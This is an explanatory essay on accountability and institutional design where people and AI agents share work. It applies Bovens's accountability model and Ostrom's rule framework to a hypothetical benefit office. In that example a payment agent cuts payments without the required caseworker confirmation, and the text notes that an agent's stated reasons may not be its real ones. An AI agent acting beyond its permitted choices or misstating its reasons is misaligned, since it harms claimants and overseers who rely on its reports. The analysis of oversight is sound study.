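# Institutional design and accountability in organisations of people and AI agents

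## Organisations of people and AI agents, and what accountability means

Companies, hospitals and public offices have begun to give some of their work to AI agents. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a case database, an email account or a payment system. Agents take cases from staff, pass them to one another and hand some of them back. Managers must still settle questions such as who may decide what, who checks the work and who repairs mistakes, but the participants, meaning all who act in the organisation, now include software as well as people. Institutional design means choosing the rules, roles, checks and remedies that answer these questions. Accountability concerns who must explain a participant's act afterwards, to whom, and with what consequences.

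### Software that advises and software that acts

A program that scores a benefit claim for risk and shows the score to a caseworker is giving advice. Nothing happens to the claimant until the caseworker acts. If the program can also ask the claimant for a missing payslip, wait for the reply, work out the entitlement, and write and send the decision letter, it is an agent, and an error may affect the claimant before any member of staff has seen the case.

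There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, which reports the views of a panel of experts in 2025, describes agentic AI as systems that pursue goals autonomously, making decisions, taking actions and adapting to changing conditions without constant human oversight. The distinction between advising and acting is also less clear in practice than in theory, because a program that only makes recommendations effectively decides the cases if staff accept every recommendation without reading it.

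Agents also hand work to other agents. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, points out that several agents may have planned, retrieved, checked and rewritten something before it reaches a person. The lawyer or engineer who receives it may have no way of seeing how the agents divided the work.

It is hard to measure how widely organisations use AI agents, because most surveys count AI of every kind together. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 88% of the organisations surveyed used AI somewhere in 2025, but the share that had deployed agents was in single digits in nearly every business function. Agents were therefore a small part of organisational AI in 2025, though their share may have grown since. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) put the use of any AI at about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees in June 2026, up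 from about 12% in late 2023. Only 10% of those adopters said they used it extensively. The ONS figure is lower than Stanford's partly because surveys of senior executives give much higher rates than the official survey does. Digital.govt.nz, a New Zealand government site, lists 545 uses of AI in 59 public organisations in 2026, about double the previous count, with the social sector among those reporting the most.

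### A housing-benefit office

Suppose a public office that helps low-income tenants with their rent has twelve caseworkers and receives 4,000 claims a week. Without software, each caseworker would have to handle about 333 claims in a 37-hour week, with less than seven minutes for each, so the office uses AI agents.

The office uses four AI agents, three of which it built itself. An intake agent reads each application and asks for missing documents, an assessment agent works out whether the household qualifies and for how much, and a payment agent starts, changes and stops the payments. The office bought the fourth, a fraud-check agent, from a vendor. The office is the deployer of all four, meaning the organisation that puts them to use, but the fraud-check agent has an outside developer.

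Caseworkers can correct the assessment agent's decisions, and their corrections feed back into the agent, so those made one week affect its decisions the next. Caseworkers who read the agent's decisions all day may in turn adopt its standard for a normal claim.

### Institution and organisation

The benefit office is an organisation, meaning a body with staff, a budget, equipment and the capacity to sign a contract. An institution is the set of rules, norms and habits that structures how participants deal with one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied institutions in this sense, using a framework that breaks such sets of rules into parts. In the benefit office, the institution includes the statutory conditions for a claim, the understanding that nobody reopens a colleague's case without talking to her first, and the habit of clearing the week's fraud flags in one batch on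 Friday afternoon.

In everyday English, "institution" and "organisation" often mean the same thing, but one institution can cover several organisations. The rules on appeals, for example, bind the office, the tribunal and the tenant. An organisation can also keep its name, building and staff while most of its institution changes. This is roughly what happens on the day the assessment agent goes live, when twelve people who used to decide claims start correcting the agent's decisions at the same desks.

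Norms and habits are difficult to carry over when some participants are software. Liu calls a group of agents a partial analogue of a human organisation. The agents divide work, coordinate and follow routines as people do, but these patterns are maintained by prompts, memory, data formats, automatic checks and permissions rather than by motivation, identity and trust. A new caseworker learns the rule about colleagues' cases by spending a fortnight in the office. The assessment agent will follow it only if somebody has written it into the agent's instructions or permissions, or if the agent has picked up the pattern through training or the caseworkers' corrections. Jai Ganesh, a technology executive on the panel of MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that agents need explicit roles, limits and thresholds for passing a case upwards, where managers and workers have relied on judgement. Much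 of what staff know about their office's rules is unwritten, and some of it, such as the Friday habit, would look bad in writing.

### An actor and a forum

"Accountability" began in bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders of his realm to account for what they owned, which royal agents assessed and listed in the Domesday Books. The word now usually refers to authorities answering to citizens, almost the reverse of subjects accounting to their sovereign. Its meaning has also become vague. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it.

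A narrow definition of accountability suits design best. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be one official or a whole agency. A forum is the person or body owed this explanation, such as a manager, a court, a regulator, a journalist or an affected person. The forum need not be the actor's superior. For example, a court reviews the decisions of an office to which it has delegated nothing.

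An accountability relationship has three phases. Suppose an auditor notices that the benefit office refused twice as many claims in March as in February. In the information phase, the office reports what it did and why, with figures and procedures. In the debate phase, the auditor questions the report, asking whether the rules changed, the claimants changed, or someone adjusted the assessment agent. In the judgement phase, the auditor reaches a verdict, which can have consequences.

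Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires that last step. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require that consequences be possible, though not that they be used, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information on its own terms. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen secure redress without the power to punish formally, and because a forum may also approve or reward. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman can report to parliament, which presses the minister, who presses the agency. The stricter view is more useful for organisations with agents. Software can easily produce large numbers of records, so the information phase is the easiest to provide and the one most easily mistaken for full accountability.

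Several neighbouring words need keeping apart from this one.

*Transparency* means that information about conduct is available. If the benefit office publishes its refusal rates, it is transparent, even if no forum has to read them and nobody has to answer for them. Cranefield and Oren report a scale from the political scientist Jonathan Fox. At the lowest level, an institution gives access to existing information. At the next level, outsiders can demand answers, which Fox counts as a soft form of accountability. The hard form also requires the capacity to sanction or compensate.

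*Responsibility* commonly means either a duty to perform a task or the link between someone's conduct and a past outcome, which depends on what that person knew and could do. Either can exist without accountability. A programmer may cause a wrong refusal and never hear of it, while the director, who had no part in it, has to explain it to the council. Business managers make a similar distinction in a RACI matrix, a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Several people may be responsible for carrying out an activity, but only one is accountable for it.

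*Liability* is a related legal concept, in which a rule attaches a penalty or a duty to pay to a breach. An office can settle a claim for damages without explaining anything to the family that brought it, and an official may have to defend a policy before the council even when no legal liability is involved.

Bovens also separates accountability from *control*, which is broader. Orders, budgets and software permissions direct conduct beforehand without requiring anyone to justify their actions. Accountability comes after the act, although an actor who expects to be questioned often behaves differently in advance.

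### Whether an agent can be the actor

When MIT Sloan Management Review asked its panel whether holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches, 69% agreed and 25% disagreed. These figures record opinions, and the survey question combined whether software can be held accountable with whether doing so requires new management approaches. Several panellists who disagreed objected mainly to the idea that accountability could pass from people to software. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF said that software cannot be accountable for its decisions and actions, and that the people who make and deploy it are.

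Cranefield and Oren instead ask what an agent would need in order to take part in accountability by giving accounts, demanding them from others, and improving as a result. Going through the phases of accountability shows that the two positions are less opposed than they sound. An agent can supply records and respond to questions, though its stated reasons may not be its real ones. After a judgement, people can retrain it, narrow its permissions or switch it off.

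Any of this is unlikely to affect an agent the way consequences affect a person. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to prioritise goals for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions. That holds if its designers built it to weigh sanctions. Liu describes agents that people can copy, reset and redeploy with few social consequences, and that do not experience responsibility as a moral burden. Retraining such an agent is closer to repair than to punishment. An office that wants the prospect of consequences to influence conduct should attach them to people or organisations, although some philosophers argue that, for some harms, no person can fairly bear them (the "responsibility gap").

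### What accountability is for

Bovens finds three purposes behind the demand for accountability, and each gives a different test of a design. The democratic purpose is control. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to officials, and each accounts to whoever delegated to them. A design passes if the people who delegated can find out what officials are doing and change it. The constitutional purpose is to prevent power from concentrating, which takes courts, auditors and similar bodies strong enough to uncover and deter abuse. The third purpose is learning. Officials who regularly have to explain their results get feedback on them and a reason to do better.

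A design can do well on one test and badly on another. Judicial review limits abuse of power, but it also lets judges overrule an elected legislature's decisions. Bovens warns that very strict democratic control may turn an agency into a rule-obsessed bureaucracy, and that heavy anti-corruption procedure can leave an organisation less able to reflect on its work. The benefit office could have a similar problem if managers log each correction against a caseworker's name and make her defend it every month. The managers would gain control, but she might make fewer corrections, and the assessment agent learns from those corrections.

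Cranefield and Oren illustrate the learning purpose of accountability with an invented earthquake-relief operation. A supply robot arrives hours late and the human operator asks why. The robot had given way to a rescue robot and then met an obstacle missing from its map. It had not requested a new aerial survey because its rules allowed one only if the map was at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum age to one hour for all robots and postpones maintenance so that the mapping drones can fly more often. A few days later several drones fail for lack of maintenance, and the operator has to answer to a supervisor for not consulting a technician. This is an easy case because the robots give complete and truthful reasons. It is still realistic about remedies, since the fix for the first fault causes the second and the operator goes from being the forum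 in one inquiry to the actor in the next.

The same authors think that preventing concentrations of power probably matters less among software agents than in human society. That is harder to accept for organisations that mix people and agents. Twelve caseworkers with different leanings share discretion over housing benefit claims, whereas one assessment agent applies the same leanings to all 4,000. Whoever configures that agent has more influence over who gets the benefit than any caseworker had. If the vendor sells its fraud check to forty other offices, it also influences decisions there.

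### A wrong refusal

The benefit office refuses a family that qualifies. The mother works irregular shifts, and the intake agent recorded an unusually good month as her normal income. The fraud-check agent flagged the difference between that figure and last year's. After months of corrections from caseworkers who tended to side with the flags, the assessment agent refused the claim. No caseworker opened the file. The payment agent stopped the money, and the family's rent is due in nine days.

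So many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider can hardly tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. In this office, the contributors include software, a vendor and the caseworkers, whose part was the corrections they made to other people's claims.

He also describes the reverse difficulty, the problem of many eyes, in which a public body answers to several forums that apply different standards. Elected councillors may ask whether the policy is working, and a court may ask whether the refusal was lawful. An auditor or ombudsman may ask whether the procedure was sound, a professional body whether a member met its code, and a tenants' group how many other families are in the same position. The vendor has a contract with the office but not with the family.

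Putting the matter right also involves several tasks. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies, drawn from work on public services: redress, which here means paying the benefit; compensation for harm already done; sanctions on those responsible; and steps to prevent the error from happening again. A caseworker with the right permissions could reverse the refusal this afternoon but could not alter the vendor's fraud check. That would take the vendor's engineers, who cannot pay the benefit. Who must explain the refusal to the family, who else is entitled to an explanation, and who can put it right?

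## Mapping the situation and its rules

To work out who should answer for refusing the family's claim, someone first has to find out how the office really decides claims, including the steps that nobody wrote down. The Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework, which Ostrom developed with colleagues at Indiana University, offers a procedure for this. *Institutional analysis*, by Epstein, Villamayor-Tomas and Schoon, traces the framework back to research on public services in metropolitan areas. Researchers later applied it widely to fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where people share a resource and need rules about who may take how much.

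### The action situation

The framework's unit of analysis is the action situation, in which participants choose actions that together produce an outcome. Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, divides it into seven parts: the participants, their positions, the actions open to them, the information they have, the control each has over the outcome, the possible outcomes, and the costs and benefits of each action and outcome.

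Ostrom's participants are people or organisations. Including AI agents extends the term, but software that holds a position and selects among actions fits better as a participant than as equipment. An analyst who treated the assessment agent as equipment would map its way of deciding claims as a technical fact, like the size of the waiting room, and would have no reason to ask who gave it the job of refusing people.

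Polski and Ostrom's *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design* describes two ways to begin an analysis. For a new policy, the analyst can work forwards from the planned activity to its likely outcomes. For an established one, she can start from an outcome that looks wrong and work backwards, asking when and where it occurs, who takes part, and how it comes about. The benefit office needs to work backwards. Suppose a tribunal overturned 40 of its refusals last quarter, and 31 of those claims had a fraud flag, although only 15% of all claims do. Caseworkers review the flagged claims on Friday afternoons. The analyst can therefore map a narrow situation, in which a caseworker on a Friday afternoon has a list of flagged claims that the assessment agent has already decided. She can confirm each decision, correct it or ask the tenant for more documents.

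Three outside factors shape an action situation. The first is the physical and technical conditions. The office has about 600 flagged claims a week, or 50 for each caseworker. Reading 50 files at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours, but the caseworkers set aside three. Their screen also has a button that selects the whole list. The second factor is the community, which covers what the participants know, value and expect of one another. Most of these caseworkers have seen real fraud and assume that a flag is usually right. The third factor is the rules.

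Polski and Ostrom show how rules, community and the physical world combine by comparing a road junction in Minneapolis with one in Boston, an example they admit is contrived and exaggerated. Neither junction has a traffic signal, and the police in both cities give traffic a low priority. Drivers in Minneapolis take turns, while drivers in Boston all enter the traffic circle at once. The cities differ in the shape of the junction, the state of the road, the temperament of the drivers and the rule on who has right of way. An analyst who looked only at the right-of-way rule might copy it from Minneapolis to Boston without getting the same result. Ostrom still concentrates on rules, partly because they may be easier to change than a community or the physical world.

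### Seven types of rule

Ostrom defines a rule as a shared understanding among participants about what they must, must not or may do, with some prospect of enforcement. She sorts rules by the part of the action situation each one directly changes, and a rule's main verb is usually a good guide to its type.

*Position rules* (the verb is "be") create the positions that participants fill. The benefit office's manual creates three: caseworker, team manager and automated assessor. *Boundary rules* (the verb is "enter" or "leave") determine who can take up a position and how they leave it. Caseworkers must pass a six-week course before they may decide claims.

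*Choice rules* ("do"), sometimes called authority rules, cover what the holder of a position must, must not or may do at a given point. In one of Ostrom's examples, a social worker cannot authorise a welfare payment unless the applicant's income is below a set level for the family's size. In the benefit office, the payment agent may stop a payment only after a caseworker has confirmed the refusal.

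*Aggregation rules* ("jointly affect") apply when several participants share control of one decision. For example, the assessment agent and a caseworker must both agree before the office refuses a flagged claim. The rule is incomplete unless it also covers what happens if they disagree or one of them never responds. Ostrom describes laboratory experiments by Grether, Isaac and Plott that simulated committees allocating airport landing slots by unanimous agreement. The experimenters tried three fallbacks: the existing allocation continued, a random draw reassigned the slots, or slots moved from those with the most to those with few or none. The fallback strongly influenced what the committees agreed. The benefit office's software treats silence as agreement, a default setting that nobody at the office chose. As a result, a refusal that no caseworker has looked at takes effect on Friday evening.

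*Information rules* ("send" or "receive") govern what participants learn. The fraud-check agent must give the caseworker a reason for every flag. *Payoff rules* ("pay" or "receive") attach rewards and costs to what participants do. A caseworker's annual appraisal counts the claims she has closed. *Scope rules* ("occur") restrict outcomes but not how participants reach them. Every claim must end in an award or a refusal within fourteen days.

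*Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) lists the default conditions that hold when each type of rule is absent. Without a choice rule, for example, participants can take any physically possible action. Habit and embarrassment stop people from taking many of these actions, but an AI agent can do whatever its permissions allow, which may be far more than anyone in the organisation intended.

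Rules also affect parts of the situation that they don't directly change. In Ostrom's example, a city limits the number of taxi licences. This is a boundary rule, but it also raises drivers' earnings and may leave passengers waiting longer. If the benefit office required two caseworkers to agree on every refusal, it would change an aggregation rule, and tenants would probably notice a delay.

### Who may change the rules

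Participants make rules by following other rules, and the IAD framework separates three levels. At the operational level, participants make day-to-day decisions. Collective-choice rules determine who may change the operational rules and how. Constitutional rules determine who may change the collective-choice rules. Polski and Ostrom use American banks as an example. Before 1994, a bank could open branches across state lines only where state law allowed it. At the collective-choice level, the bank could lobby the legislators who made the rules. At the constitutional level, the US constitution governed which legislature could bind which states.

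In the benefit office, a caseworker who confirms a flagged refusal is acting at the operational level. The risk score at which the fraud-check agent raises a flag is an operational rule, so setting that score is a collective choice. The vendor set it at installation. If there are too many false flags, staff would probably expect their manager to change the score, but the contract requires her to get the vendor's consent. Only the council can change who has this power, because doing so means renegotiating the contract. An analyst who looked only at the operational level would see twelve caseworkers confirming flags but miss the vendor and the council, whose decisions determine how many flags there are.

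The caseworkers' corrections complicate this scheme because each one is an operational decision about a single claim that also affects later claims. Twelve people are in effect changing an operational rule every week, without a meeting and mostly without knowing it. The office has no collective-choice rule for this because, before it used agents, correcting one claim had no effect on the next.

### A grammar for rules

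"We always do it this way" and "you must do it this way" describe different things, and staff often mix them up. Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, proposed a way to parse such statements in 1995, and a later version forms a chapter of Ostrom's book. It has five components:

- the attribute, which identifies the participants to whom the statement applies
- the deontic, which is "must", "must not" or "may"
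- the aim, which is the action or outcome in question
- the conditions, which fix when and where the statement applies
- the "or else", which is the consequence of breaking it

A statement with all five components is a rule. Without the "or else" it is a norm, and if it also lacks a deontic it is a shared strategy, something people do because it seems sensible. Ostrom's example of a norm is a sign on a shared microwave at the University of Michigan saying that users must clean up their own mess. The sign stated no penalty, so users who ignored it had only their conscience and other users' reactions to fear.

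The aim must be something a participant could do or not do. If the office's software makes an act impossible, that limit is a technical condition, not a rule in this grammar, though designers of AI agents often use such limits in place of rules.

A manager learning how the benefit office works might hear the first of these three statements from a caseworker and find the other two in the manual.

| Statement | Attribute | Deontic | Aim | Conditions | Or else |
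|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We clear the flags in one go on Fridays." | Caseworkers | None | Confirm all flagged decisions together | Friday afternoon | None |
| "Tenants must report a change of income within a month, or else the office will recover any overpayment." | Tenants | Must | Report the change | Within a month of the change | The office recovers the money |
| "Caseworkers must open the file before confirming a refusal, or else the refusal is void." | Caseworkers | Must | Open the file | Before confirming a refusal | The refusal is void (apparently) |

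The Friday statement is a shared strategy. The other two look like rules, but a statement containing "or else" is a rule only if it passes Ostrom's three tests. People with the authority to set the consequence must have decided on it together. Another rule or norm must permit or oblige somebody to impose it. And somebody must have the job of checking whether participants comply.

The statement about tenants passes. Parliament set the consequence, the law allows the office to deduct money that it would otherwise have to pay, and the fraud-check agent compares declared incomes with tax records. The statement about opening files fails two of the tests. The office's directors agreed on the consequence, but they gave nobody the power to declare a refusal void. The system records which files caseworkers open, but nobody looks at the record. Despite its wording, the statement has no "or else", so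 the office has a working rule against tenants' mistakes and at most a norm against its own.

Crawford and Ostrom model a norm by adding an amount δₒ to a participant's payoff for obeying it (pride, or a good reputation) and subtracting an amount δ_b for breaking it (guilt, or other people's disapproval). She obeys when δₒ + δ_b is greater than *b*, her gain from breaking the norm. If skipping a file is worth 5 to a tired caseworker and the two amounts add up to 3, she skips it. A 30% chance of a penalty worth 10 would reduce her expected payoff from skipping by 3, and she would then open the file. Part of the original 3 depends on whether colleagues would notice, and on a busy Friday they probably would not. An AI agent may have no equivalent of pride or guilt, so a norm that works among caseworkers may have no effect on it.

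### Oversight by teams in medicine

The best worked example of the seven rule types applied to AI comes from medicine. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) maps how clinicians in England and Wales oversee one another's decisions, and considers how AI tools might affect each type of rule. Morgan and colleagues found that clinical oversight seldom rests on one person, whereas AI policy often relies on a "human in the loop", a person who can step in before a system does harm.

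A hospital names a responsible consultant for each patient, but a meeting of several specialists may decide the treatment, and each specialist may remain liable for their own field. Senior doctors ask juniors how they reached a recommendation, which tests the recommendation and trains the junior. Professional bodies, regulators and courts oversee all of this from outside. For this reason, Morgan and colleagues prefer the phrase "team in the loop".

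Going through the rule types one at a time also exposed problems that a general discussion of oversight might miss. Under the boundary rules, doctors qualify for senior positions by doing junior work. If AI tools take over that work, fewer senior doctors may later be able to notice when a tool goes wrong. Under the payoff rules, a consultant has more professional reason to train a junior colleague than to improve a piece of software. The position rules raise a staffing problem. Data specialists could question an AI tool on the doctors' behalf, but the health service has put them on administrative pay scales, struggles to keep them, and has few in senior posts.

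Questioning does not always work well among people either. Juniors may hesitate to challenge a consultant, or even to mention relevant facts. Morgan et al. expect an AI tool's errors to be harder to spot and understand on the ward than a colleague's, because colleagues share a context and can explain themselves.

They drew their evidence mainly from published literature and used only the part of Ostrom's framework that deals with rules. They call the work a research direction and ask for empirical studies. The claim that oversight in medicine is teamwork seems well supported, but they did not test whether a team catches more of an AI tool's errors than a single reviewer does, or whether the problems they foresee actually occur.

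A later framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), divides oversight more explicitly. In its example, a radiologist overrides a single wrong output, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across cases, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it and report to the vendor. In Ostrom's terms, the radiologist works at the operational level and the committee at the collective-choice level. The example shows how a hospital could allocate these tasks, but it is not evidence that this works.

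### Written rules and rules in use

Published guidance is weak evidence of what people on a ward or in an office do. Ostrom distinguishes rules in form, which exist on paper, from rules in use, which participants know and follow. She counts a rule as a working rule if participants would refer to it to explain and justify their actions to a colleague. Even a clear written rule leaves room for interpretation. For example, Ostrom asks whether an employee who sits at her desk for the required hours but daydreams about a holiday is following the rules.

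Written rules are much easier to study than unwritten ones. Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues were the first to try coding legislation with Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, using two American laws. Anyone could code the benefit office's manual the same way in a few days. This would produce an accurate inventory of the manual's rules, including the one that caseworkers must open each file.

To find the rules in use, the analyst has to watch people work, read the system's records and ask questions. In this office's records, one caseworker confirmed 50 refusals in four minutes, and several others did much the same. Polski and Ostrom advise analysts to ask who follows a rule and why, and who does not. Here, one new caseworker opens every file. Her colleagues tell her that she has to keep up, because the unread claims pile up on everybody else. They have begun to say "must", which Ostrom treats as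 a sign that a strategy may have turned into a norm. The office now has a norm of approving in batches, which contradicts the manual.

The caseworkers have three hours for more than eight hours' work, so they are not simply being lazy. If the manager ordered them to follow the manual, they would probably open each file for a few seconds, and the record of opened files would stop being informative.

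Studying agents takes different fieldwork, because an agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. The analyst can read an agent's instructions and permissions and compare them with what it did. The assessment agent's instructions tell it to treat a flag as one factor among several, but according to its records it refuses nine flagged claims in ten, a pattern it picked up from months of corrections. This belongs on the map because it affects tenants much as a rule would. It is not quite a rule in use, because Ostrom's definition requires a shared understanding and nobody in the office knows about the pattern.

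### The office's map

The table sets the benefit office's rules beside its practice.

| Type of rule | In the manual | In practice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | There are caseworkers, a team manager and an automated assessor | The office fills all three positions | Nobody has the job of supervising the agents |
| Boundary | Caseworkers must pass a six-week course | New versions of the fraud-check agent start work when the vendor releases them | No test for a new version and no procedure for withdrawing one |
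| Choice | The payment agent may stop a payment only after a caseworker confirms the refusal | The agent also reduces payments, sometimes to a few pounds, without confirmation | The manual covers stopping a payment but not reducing it |
| Aggregation | The assessment agent and a caseworker must agree to refuse a flagged claim | Caseworkers confirm in batches, and silence counts as agreement | The office never decided what should happen if a caseworker does not respond |
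| Information | The fraud-check agent must give a reason for every flag | The reason does not appear on the screen for batches | Caseworkers confirm refusals without seeing the reason |
| Payoff | Appraisals count the claims a caseworker closes | A correction takes ten minutes and earns her nothing | A wrong refusal costs the tenant a great deal and the office almost nothing |
| Scope | Every claim ends in an award or a refusal within fourteen days | Doubtful claims become refusals as the deadline approaches | The office cannot keep paying while it checks |

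Several of these gaps contributed to the refusal of the family's claim. A caseworker confirmed it in a Friday batch without seeing that the flag rested on one unusually good month. Reading the file would have slowed her down and gained her nothing. Even if she had doubted the decision, she could not have kept the payments going while she checked. The position gap makes the error likely to recur, because nobody is responsible for noticing how often the assessment agent refuses flagged claims.

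### Diagnosis and prescription

The map shows where rules are missing or ineffective, but not which rules the office should adopt. For example, the office has no rule for admitting a new version of the fraud-check agent. It could test every version, accept only one a year or stop using the agent, and the IAD framework does not rank these options. McGinnis's distinction between frameworks, theories and models explains why. A framework lists the factors that might matter, a theory makes claims about which of them cause what, and a model specifies the relationships precisely. To choose among the options, the office needs a theory of how each would affect errors and delays.

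It also needs to decide what counts as an improvement. Polski and Ostrom list six criteria for judging outcomes, including efficiency, fairness in distribution and accountability, but a faster office may be less fair, and the criteria don't determine how much speed to give up for fairness. McGinnis is uneasy about the word "design" because it suggests that analysts can give a community unbiased advice about its institutions. He thinks "diagnosis" describes recent work better, particularly the search for missing institutions. Polski and Ostrom are more comfortable with "design", but they too warn against using an arrangement that worked in one place as a blueprint for another. That warning applies even to Ostrom's eight design principles, her best-known attempt to generalise about what successful institutions have in common.

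Epstein and colleagues point out further weaknesses. Most of the cases behind this research concern small communities that share a single resource. Critics also say it concentrates on cooperation and neglects power and conflict. Both points matter for the benefit office, where the vendor can refuse to change the risk score and the tenants have no part in making the rules. The research also tends to describe institutions at one point in time, with little on how they change. A map of this office would go out of date quickly because the assessment agent keeps changing.

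## Choosing design principles from Ostrom's work

Ostrom's design principles give some guidance on filling the gaps in the benefit office's rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that had looked after a shared resource for a long time with others that had failed. Her successful cases included irrigation farmers in Spain and villages in Switzerland and Japan that shared pasture or forest. Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that such communities could not organise themselves, and recommended that a government or a private owner take over.

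Ostrom's eight principles summarise the general features that the successful communities shared. The communities had no specific rule in common, such as one way of dividing the water.

### The eight principles and their record

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested the eight principles against 91 later studies and split three of them into two parts each. For 77 cases from the studies, it recorded whether the community met each principle and whether it managed its resource successfully. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so the totals below differ between principles. The last two columns count the successes among communities with and without each principle.

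| Principle | Meaning | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. User boundaries | It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1B. Resource boundaries | It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2A. Local fit | The rules on use suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2B. Proportionality | What users get is in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
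| 3. Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4A. Monitoring | Somebody checks the resource and the users' conduct | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4B. Accountable monitors | The monitors are users or answer to users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on how serious the offence is and its context | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
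| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Right to organise | Outside authorities accept that users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nesting | Larger systems have several layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

For every principle in the table, communities that met it succeeded more often. The association is statistically significant at the 5% level for every principle except nesting, where it is significant only at the 10% level. The nine purely theoretical studies in the review were much more critical of the principles than the empirical studies were.

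Accountable monitors have the best record. Cox and colleagues describe two guarded forests in Nepal. In one, the households that used the forest paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, users had no part in supervising them, and people were beginning to take too much timber. The benefit office would resemble the second forest if it left the vendor to check how often its own fraud flags were wrong.

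These figures are correlations, and some may reflect reverse causation. A study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble.

Single principles also matter less than combinations. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases under a stricter definition of success that required a healthy resource and no problems of conflict or trust. Successful communities met 8.7 of the eleven components on average, and unsuccessful ones met 4.3. The researchers then looked for combinations that recurred among cases with the same outcome, and found that no component was enough by itself. Local fit and proportionality often occurred together in successful cases and rarely in failures. Graduated sanctions improved the odds further, although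 they have one of the weaker records in the table.

The best combination also depended on the resource. Clear membership mattered more for mobile resources, such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for stationary ones, such as forests. Only 27 of the 69 cases had complete data, so the exact combinations are uncertain, but the general finding is still useful to a designer. If the benefit office introduced graduated penalties for unread files but still gave caseworkers three hours for a full day's reading, the penalties would probably achieve little because the office would be ignoring local fit.

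### What the office shares

All this evidence concerns common-pool resources, so an organisation needs to ask whether it has one. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, give the two standard tests: it is difficult to exclude anyone from the resource, and whatever one user takes is no longer there for the others. A fishery passes both tests. A doughnut fails the first because its owner can easily keep it from other people, and street lighting fails the second because one person's use leaves as much light for everybody else.

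In the benefit office, the best candidate for a commons is the attention of the caseworkers who review flagged claims. They have 36 hours between them on a Friday, which is enough to review only 216 of the 600 flagged claims. A flag on a sound claim takes up minutes that a doubtful claim needed. The fraud-check agent uses this time whenever it raises a flag, and the vendor pays nothing for it. The office is partly responsible for this commons, because the manager could cap the flags at 216 a week if the vendor agreed.

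A computing budget is even easier to divide, since each agent can have its own quota. It is a commons only when several agents draw on a single account without individual limits.

The claims database is different, because reading a record does not use it up. But an agent can write something false there that every other agent then relies on, as happened with the mother's unusually good month. This is closer to polluting a river than to overfishing it, and Cox and colleagues expect pollution and overuse to need different arrangements.

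Public trust loosely passes both tests. Every office that uses the vendor's software benefits from people's trust in automated decisions, and a scandal at one office may reduce that trust for all of them. But nobody can set a safe rate of use, because nobody can measure how much trust there is or how fast it recovers.

Many problems in an organisation involve no shared resource. When the intake agent recorded the wrong income, for example, it simply made a mistake. Resource boundaries and proportionality do not apply to such problems, because there is nothing to divide or replenish. Local fit applies only in the general sense that rules should suit the work. Monitoring, sanctions, appeals and a say in the rules may still be sensible, but the case for them has to come from ordinary administration, because the evidence from forests and fisheries does not cover these problems.

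### A simulation of six principles

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) tested the first six principles on software agents. The team wrote the principles as formulas in the Event Calculus, a logic for working out what is true after a series of events. One formula gives an agent the power to vote if the ballot is open, the agent is a member and it has not already voted. According to the paper, the team used the formulas as a specification and rewrote them by hand as ordinary program code for the experiments, although Pitt and Mertzani later described the rules as directly executed.

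The simulation had 100 members and 20 outsiders, who could physically take from the pool but had no permission to. Half of the outsiders took units anyway. The pool held up to 10,000 units and refilled at a rate that changed every 50 steps. The team ran each combination of principles 100 times, for up to 500 steps each time.

When all members obeyed the rules, pools with boundaries alone ran out after about 140 steps. With a rule for allocating units as well, about a fifth of the pools lasted more than twice as long. When members could also vote on the allocation rule, every pool survived.

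The team then made half of the members disobedient, taking up to 20% more than their share, and added accidental errors. Under the first three principles, four-fifths of the pools ran out within 140 steps. With monitoring, most pools survived, but the system expelled members for a first offence and lost far more than 50 of the 100 members, many of them for accidental errors. Graduated sanctions prevented every collapse and kept many more members in the system. Appeals kept still more, although a few pools collapsed early because some members who had broken the rules on purpose won their appeals.

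Each check on a member used up 50 units from the pool. When all members were obedient, checking 10% of them at each step emptied every pool before step 150. When half were disobedient, the same rate of checking saved 70% of the pools, while checking only 1% saved none. An office therefore needs to estimate how often its agents go wrong before it decides how much to check.

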